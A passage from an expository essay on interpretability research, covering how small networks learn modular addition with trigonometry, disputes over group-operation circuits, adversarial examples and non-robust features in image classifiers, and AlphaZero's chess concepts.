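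| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would leave a gap of only about 0.0015. The network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Evidence from inside the network

The first clue was that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the table of weights that encodes the numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, whereas an arbitrary code would have spread over all of them. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

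The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the matching directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained more than 90% of the variation in the neurons' combined activity. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

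Nanda and colleagues then deleted frequencies from the network's scores. Deleting any of the five seriously harmed performance, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines also lowered the loss, so the description performed slightly better than the network itself.

This network is about as well understood as any that researchers have studied, if understanding is measured by how well they can predict the effects of interventions. The evidence is strongest for how the network encodes the numbers and scores the answers. What the neurons do in between was less certain, and later researchers disagreed about it.

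### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock algorithm and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They used a modulus of 59 and trained some transformers with attention switched off, so both numbers always received the same fixed weight. The clock algorithm requires multiplying two quantities, and attention gives a network a convenient way to do this. Without attention, the network still placed the numbers on circles but then averaged the two points.

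On a 12-hour clock, the points for 8 and 6 lie at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues compared this to picking out a pair of opposite pizza slices. This method requires absolute values instead of multiplication, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ordinary neurons can together produce an absolute value.

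The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. More generally, the pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it shrinks for some differences between a and b. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the network to one circle, which left it with 32.8% accuracy and complete failure at certain differences. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. If the three modules in Liu, Gan and Tegmark's network each held one circle, this would help explain why disabling any one of them did so much harm.

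Zhong and colleagues also increased the strength of attention gradually. Networks used the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks the transition came at stronger attention, and some appeared to use both algorithms at once.

Many networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. The others arranged them in lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. By this count, only a minority of the networks that can do the task use the well-known algorithm, though the test for a circle was strict and some of the others may have used slightly distorted circles.

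### A dispute over permutations

The additions on a clock form a group, which is a set of operations where doing one after another has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, but the result can depend on which reordering comes first. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two reorderings and output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one and then the other.

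Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the clock algorithm is one case of a general method. The network represents each operation a as a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers, and multiplies two matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It scores each candidate c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For a clock, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the addition network. In the main network they examined, two patterns predicted by this theory explained 85% of the variation in the scores.

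Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that the neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets. For example, reorderings can be classed as even or odd by the number of swaps they take. One neuron receives +1 if the first reordering is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. The total is zero exactly when both are even or both are odd, which is when the combined reordering is even. Other neurons use the same cancellation to detect when a particular object is certainly not in a particular position. The 25 pairs of object and position are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings.

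This account predicts that the network would do better if the neurons' usual function were replaced with an absolute value. The usual function turns negative totals into zero, so a total of −2 looks the same as a match, and the network needs extra neurons to make up for the lost information. When Stander and colleagues made the replacement, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence would fit cosets equally well.

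Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts missed part of the structure. The weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, as turning a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A neuron built from these vectors shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each into a computer program that used it as a shortcut to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network without testing every question. The program based on the coset explanation never proved a minimum above 0%. The one based on the new explanation proved a minimum of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every question. It proved only 0% for roughly half of the networks, many of which were found not to fit the explanation.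 A 0% result doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since a clumsy translation into a program could also cause it.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results supported the same conclusion as before. An explanation can therefore predict the results of the interventions its proponents chose and still be wrong about the mechanism. The researchers disagreed even though they had tiny networks, every possible input and a complete mathematical theory of the task.

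### One method or several?

In 2025, two related groups of researchers argued that the addition networks were more alike than their names suggested. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described a template based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

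A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, so the networks use a looser method. Each neuron responds to a band of answers that are close together when the numbers are arranged in the order set by its frequency. Bands from different frequencies overlap most at the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for supposed clock networks, pizza networks and networks without any attention layer.

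Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and disputed the clock itself. They modelled the total input to a neuron in the first layer as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are offsets that training sets. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency trace out a flat disc, which is the pizza arrangement. If the offsets are unrelated, they trace out the surface of a doughnut. The clock's circle cannot arise in either case.

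Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a trained clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found the same disc that appears in a pizza network. Across hundreds of new networks with a modulus of 59, the offsets were nearly equal whether attention was on or off. The doughnut appeared only when a network received the two encoded numbers side by side instead of combined. They concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

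If they are right, the original explanation still holds for the circles, the handful of frequencies and the final scores, but not for the multiplication in the middle. Researchers were still revising this central step nearly three years after Nanda and colleagues published the explanation, even though the network is one of the most studied of its size.

As with the lobster's rhythm, the number of mechanisms depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They estimate this by comparing the networks' internal activity. To test this estimate, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list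 and two count its entries. The average similarity score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So two networks can share a method to a degree, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the clock and the pizza are "the same".

Researchers have also found trigonometry in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. It, too, encoded the numbers as waves and combined them in line with the trigonometric identities.

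Modular multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks that multiplied appeared to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of Fourier transform. With a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of a single fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The paper places the numbers around the circle in order of their exponents, which nobody had yet tried with these networks. Only a few frequencies then remain, and the network can be described simply as adding angles, like the networks that learn modular addition.

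### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three medium-sized models and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line representing overall size. They proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm, and supported this with interventions.

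*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from researchers at Anthropic, describes a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, which is addition modulo 10. The model's own explanation of how it had done the sum was the carry-the-one method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, such as favouring answers within a certain range.

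These accounts may describe the same process at different levels, since a neuron whose activation follows a wave will make some answers more likely than others. They also concern different models, and none is nearly as complete as the work on small networks.

### What took the place of physics

Gurnee and colleagues' claim that training constraints can do the work of physical ones gets its fairest test here, because researchers can vary the constraints one at a time. The best studied is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At each training step it shrinks every weight slightly, in addition to the usual adjustment:

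w ← w − η ∂L/∂w − ηλw

In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the learning rate η was 0.001 and the weight decay coefficient λ was 1, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps.

This pressure explains the delayed jump in accuracy. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training questions. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit while its accuracy on unseen questions stayed poor. The circuit answers all the questions with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay then removed what the network had memorised. Accuracy on unseen questions jumped during this last stage. With weaker weight decay, the jump came much later, and without weight decay or a similar penalty, it never came.

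With enough training questions, the networks improved on seen and unseen questions at the same time, with no long period of memorisation.

Economy also influences which general solution a network finds. In the permutation task, two of the matrix representations are the same size, but networks learn one of them much more often. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons a complete circuit needs, which is at least 25 for the common representation and at least 100 for the other. They also found that networks that departed in one particular way from their explanation of the networks had larger weights and a higher loss. In this case, the networks that fit the explanation were also more economical, as Gurnee and colleagues' argument would suggest.

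Architecture shapes the solution more directly, determining whether the neurons' inputs form a disc or a doughnut and affecting how many frequencies appear. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the numbers uses every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding either a trainable encoding or another layer greatly reduces that number. But these constraints don't determine the details. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned different representations, in a different order. They called this weak universality, meaning that the networks share principles but not particular circuits.

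The symmetry of the task did the most to narrow the search. Raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves a + b unchanged, and adding one 113 times returns to the starting number. A network that treats "add one" as the same linear operation from every starting number must therefore use something that returns to its starting point after 113 equal steps, as a rotation does. Group theory gives the complete list of building blocks for such a representation, which for a modulus of 113 are 56 frequencies and a constant. This list is much like the list of molecules a biologist starts with, but it comes from mathematics and describes the task rather than the material of the network.

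Symmetry doesn't force a network to use these building blocks, since a memorised table would also give the right answers. Training must include constraints that penalise the table. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes building the constraints into the network from the start, for example by making it combine the two numbers in a way that ignores their order, which should make it less able to memorise.

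Training constraints limited which solutions appeared, but nobody used them to deduce the trigonometric method before looking inside the network. Researchers noticed the waves first and worked out the role of weight decay afterwards. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a "learning mechanics" that would serve interpretability as physics serves biology. They point out that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all known exactly, so training has explicit "equations of motion", and they blame the lack of a theory on complexity. Such a theory could let researchers rule out mechanisms in advance, but it is meant mostly to predict broad statistics of training, which would not by themselves identify the parts of a particular network.

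### Why other tasks may be harder

Trigonometric addition has the mildest grade of unfamiliarity because it is strange but can be expressed in human concepts. This grade applies only to the networks that researchers have explained. The networks with lines and loops in place of circles, and the permutation networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain, have not been graded yet.

The tasks also made a familiar answer more likely. Stander and colleagues list their advantages as a small network, every possible input, and a thoroughly studied problem with exact answers. They still found the work hard and the circuits surprising. For recognising a joke or judging an argument, researchers have no catalogue of building blocks to compare with a network's activity. The multiplication networks looked disorderly until someone applied the right transform, which was possible only because mathematicians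 had already invented it.

Larger models also contain many more circuits, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one. Sun and Toneva suggest saving effort by explaining a small model and then testing whether a larger one works the same way. They tried this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Similarity scores averaged 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, across a wide range of sizes, but only 0.13 between families. However, the comparison relied on circuits that other researchers had already found in these models, and a high score can help explain a larger model only if someone has already explained the smaller one.

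## Image classifiers and patterns people cannot see

The trigonometry in the addition networks was unexpected, but mathematicians already had words for it. The strongest early evidence that networks also use real patterns people don't notice came from studying a strange kind of mistake made by image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person still gets it right. In a well-known case from 2014, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it confidently as a gibbon. The attacker finds the pattern with the same calculus that trains a network, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that

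maximises L(x + δ, y) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss and ε limits the size of the change. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that answer.

Such small changes can matter because a picture contains thousands of numbers. Suppose a small picture has 3,072 numbers, each of which averages 0.02 in pictures of dogs and −0.02 in pictures of cats, but varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single number barely helps to tell dogs from cats, but the sum of all of them is positive for about 87% of dogs and negative for about 87% of cats. If an attacker lowers every number in the dog pictures by 0.04, the sum is positive for only 13% of them. So a pattern can predict the right answer well even if it is too faint to see and easy to reverse.

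### A training set with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples come from patterns like this one, which occur in the data. Most researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flaws in the networks.

They use "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers do, for any function f that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a network computes it. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

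E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all pictures. A feature is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change allowed:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, as the sum in the dog and cat example does. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

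To test whether such patterns exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories.
2. They gave each training picture a target category. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they always took the next category on the list, so that every cat had the target "deer".
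3. They altered each picture slightly until the classifier tended to give the target as its answer. Spread evenly, the largest change they allowed comes to about 0.009 per number, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They labelled the altered picture with its target.

To a person, the result looks like a set of normal pictures with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. They repeated the experiment on photographs of nine kinds of animal from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

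| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next category as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to mislead the first classifier, a second network could not have learned anything about ordinary pictures from them. In the version with the fixed rule, the new network's training pictures included no cats labelled "cat", yet it recognised many cats. It must have learned faint patterns from the altered pictures labelled "cat" that also occur in real pictures of cats. The visible contents could only have misled it, since a network that recognised cats by their ears would have labelled them "deer".

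As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the set again, using a classifier they had trained to resist attacks. That classifier relied less on faint patterns, and accuracy with the fixed rule fell to 5.8%.

Their explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered pictures. Those that learned the most from the pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

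### What else could explain the result

The journal *Distill* published several replies that year. One concern was that the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the set with random targets, so visible features explain part of that result. When trained on the set with the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The headline score for the fixed-rule set is therefore the better evidence, even though it is the lower of the two.

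*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody alters the pictures. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on ordinary pictures. The mistakes contain information about the classifier that made them. For instance, it may call a horse a frog when the background is green. Wallace concluded that Ilyas and colleagues had indirectly copied one network's knowledge into another.

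In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that the second network copies features from the first, but pointed out that copying useless features would not produce good results on new pictures. The experiments also differ, because Wallace's classifier chose the labels. Under the fixed rule, the labels depend only on the original category, so the first classifier could pass on information only through the tiny changes to the pictures.

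Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The altered pictures fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Pictures altered by the usual method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new kind of altered pictures, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for the usual method.

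Nakkiran also trained fragile networks on data that had no faint patterns to learn. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, an invisible alteration changed its answer on almost every picture. So some adversarial examples are simply flaws. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and said they had claimed only that removing flaws would not be enough to make networks robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the flaws "adversarial bugs".

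A feature can meet the definition of non-robust even if people can see part of it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed this by mixing a visible, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. But such mixtures can't explain the fixed-rule result, because an attack would change only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the visible part with the wrong category.

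### Do the patterns come from the training method?

A pattern can help a network sort pictures into ten categories but be useless for other tasks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features stay useful when a network learns without category labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Robust features kept much of their usefulness under these methods, but non-robust ones did not. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one style of training.

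This narrows the original claim but does not refute its main evidence, since the patterns still predict the categories of new pictures. A different style of training does not make a network robust either. Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels were largely fragile even when they learned from robust features.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They adjusted random noise until CLIP matched it strongly with "a photo of a bedroom". The resulting pictures still looked like noise, and they varied in as many ways as pictures that CLIP matched with a string of gibberish.

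### Do they come from overlapping features?

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from superposition inside the network, where features share neurons and so interfere slightly with one another. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If an attacker activates each of the 50 by 0.1, each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the first feature's activation, and together they add 0.5. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features together.

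Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, predicted from this that more superposition should make a network more fragile, that training against attacks should reduce superposition, and that attacks should activate unusually many features. They confirmed the first two predictions in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, except that fragility dipped when features shared units in opposite pairs.

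Nobody can directly measure superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder to study an ImageNet classifier. This is a second network that represents the first one's activity using a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of robust networks with smaller errors, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of the classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. These results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis could not test whether changing superposition in the classifier would change its robustness.

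Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the way features overlapped in small networks to predict the most damaging change to an input. A standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction as the predicted change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the networks had enough room to keep every category separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data forced the features into the same arrangement and 5% of the time when it did not.

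Stevinson and colleagues predicted how an attack meant to make an image classifier label a truck as a car would affect its scores for the other eight categories. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the network had to represent ten categories in two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between categories explains at most part of the network's fragility. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

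They also found that a training constraint, weight decay, can increase this interference. Strengthening it reduced the number of dimensions an image classifier used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay had helped produce a readable circuit in the addition networks, but here it made the categories overlap more.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern itself, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations using a toy network that had to store 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to overlap. However, the attacks were several times larger than the faint features, so the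 setup made this result very likely.

### Training networks to resist attack

In adversarial training, the network learns from the most damaging version of each picture that the attacker can find:

minimise E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)]

Researchers choose this training constraint to match a fact about human vision, that people ignore very small changes.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained network scored 90.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 95.3% for a standard one. Under attack, it scored 70.9%, while the standard network scored zero. Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes that people do notice. In one test with simulated fog, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

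Ilyas and colleagues got some of the same benefit by changing only the training data. For each original picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced the same internal activity in a robust network. They started from unrelated pictures so that other patterns would no longer predict the label. A network trained on the new pictures in the ordinary way classified 48.2% of images correctly under a weaker attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals.

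Robust networks resemble human vision more closely in some respects. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, review studies in which images designed to change a robust network's activity also changed people's judgements and the activity of monkeys' visual brain areas. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work which found that neurons in robust networks more often match concepts that people recognise.

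Salvatore and colleagues measured the remaining gap by generating pictures that a network assigns to a category with over 90% confidence, and estimating how many independent ways those pictures vary. Real pictures of one category vary in roughly 10 ways by this measure. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so nearly every picture is close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat. For the most robust of 18 networks, it was about 250. Most of the generated pictures looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

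Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks also divide pictures into categories as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time on the images made with it. That figure alone is not very informative, because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two networks, so the average for the four had to be 50%. The better test involved 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

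Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem in 2026, and the invisible patterns also occur outside the original datasets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the method of Ilyas and colleagues to five collections of medical images, where even a specialist would see only ordinary images with wrong labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that such patterns can also mislead a standard network on unaltered photographs.

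### Are the patterns alien concepts?

A pattern that people cannot see may still be translatable into human concepts, unlike an alien concept. People cannot see ultraviolet light, for example, but they can describe it precisely. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because human vision separates the robust features from the others.

People can describe some of the patterns mathematically. Goh studied features that are weighted sums of the numbers in a picture, f(x) = a·x. For these, the usefulness that survives an attack is

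E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖

when the weights a are scaled so that f has a variance of 1. Anyone who knows the weights can work out how well the feature predicts the label and how large an attack it can withstand. Goh used this to build useful, non-robust features for telling trucks from frogs by adding up many faint patterns, much as in the example of the dogs and cats.

Other patterns consist of very fine detail. Researchers trained networks on photographs filtered to keep only this detail, which look plain grey to people. The networks still chose the right one of 1,000 categories half the time. Increasing the contrast makes the detail visible, so the obstacle here is eyesight. Engstrom and colleagues regard the finding as a complement to their own. People may also be somewhat sensitive to adversarial patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment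 in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and scored well above chance on most of them.

These cases are unfamiliar but can be described in human concepts, like the trigonometry in the addition networks. It is less clear whether the patterns in the experiment with wrong labels can be. Ilyas and colleagues could add whatever made a classifier label a picture as a deer, but only by following the classifier's gradient, and they did not describe what they had added. Their result is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't favour features that people recognise. To show that these features can't be put into human concepts, someone would have to try to describe them and fail, and Engstrom and colleagues left identifying and characterising such features to future research.

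## AlphaZero's chess concepts

Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers use patterns people can't see, but they didn't try to teach anyone to recognise them. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford searched inside AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, for ideas missing from human play, and then tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

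An image classifier learns from labels that people chose, so human concepts are built into its training data. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random weights, and learned only from games against itself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* recounts that AlphaZero won a match in 2017 against Stockfish, one of the most powerful chess programs.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position z₀, the network computes

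(p, v) = f(z₀)

where p gives a probability for each possible next move and v predicts the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore promising moves and replies several moves deep, and then chooses a move. Training adjusts the network so that p gets closer to the search's choices and v gets closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays more games, which supply new training data.

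### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar concepts in the network. They expressed each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. A simple function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others, such as those for king safety and mobility, came from the formula that an older version of Stockfish uses to score positions.

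For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe, which tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to set the probe's weights and tested it on 30,000 others. If the probe predicts well, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during the network's million training steps.

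The probes could at least partly predict many human concepts, and usually predicted them much better from the trained network than from an untrained one or the raw position. Accuracy often stayed low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly across the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off in the later ones.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict v from the difference between the two players' numbers of each kind of piece. The weights in their formula settled near the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. In a similar formula with broader concepts, material (the total value of the pieces) and space mattered by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important mostly after 32,000.

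Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, noticed much the same order when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before seeing the other results. The version from 16,000 steps often misjudged the value of pieces. The version from 32,000 steps had largely overcome this, but was worse than the version from 64,000 steps at judging attacks on the king.

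So a network can develop human concepts without any human data. The most likely reason is that the rules of chess make the same concepts useful to any player. A queen, for example, is powerful no matter who is playing. The symmetry of modular addition similarly narrowed the possible solutions.

The match with human concepts was partial. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activity predicted Stockfish's measure of threats better at first, then worse. The probe for Stockfish's total score also made some large errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score favored White more than Stockfish's did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's scoring formula doesn't have to account for how an exchange will end, because other parts of the program play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues think its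 network has to look ahead. The two programs seem to divide the same problem differently, so a concept taken from one doesn't fit the other exactly.

A successful probe shows only that AlphaZero's activity is correlated with a concept, not that AlphaZero uses the concept. Probes can also find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. When McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to split the activity into patterns, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

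### Finding concepts without labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector, a list of weights for the neurons in one layer.

Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the examples come from AlphaZero's search. When the search chooses one sequence of moves over another, some concept may explain the choice. The method has three steps.

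1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, prefer different moves. The disagreement suggests that the position involves something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. Record the network's activity after each move t, both in the sequence the search chose (z⁺ₜ) and in sequences it rejected (z⁻ₜ). Ignore pairs that the search rated about equally.
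3. Find the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here v · z is the weighted sum of the activations, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a layer had three neurons, with activations of 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen sequence and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give totals of 5 and 3, so they would satisfy the condition using a single neuron. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy it too, so in practice the totals have to differ by some minimum amount. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

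To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In layer 19, the activity varied in 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. The positions themselves varied in about the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but the count can't be used to tell what the extra directions mean.

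### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors this method produces are of little interest, because they represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the vectors that passed two tests.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, they found more positions, which they call prototypes, where the vector separated the chosen moves from the rejected ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

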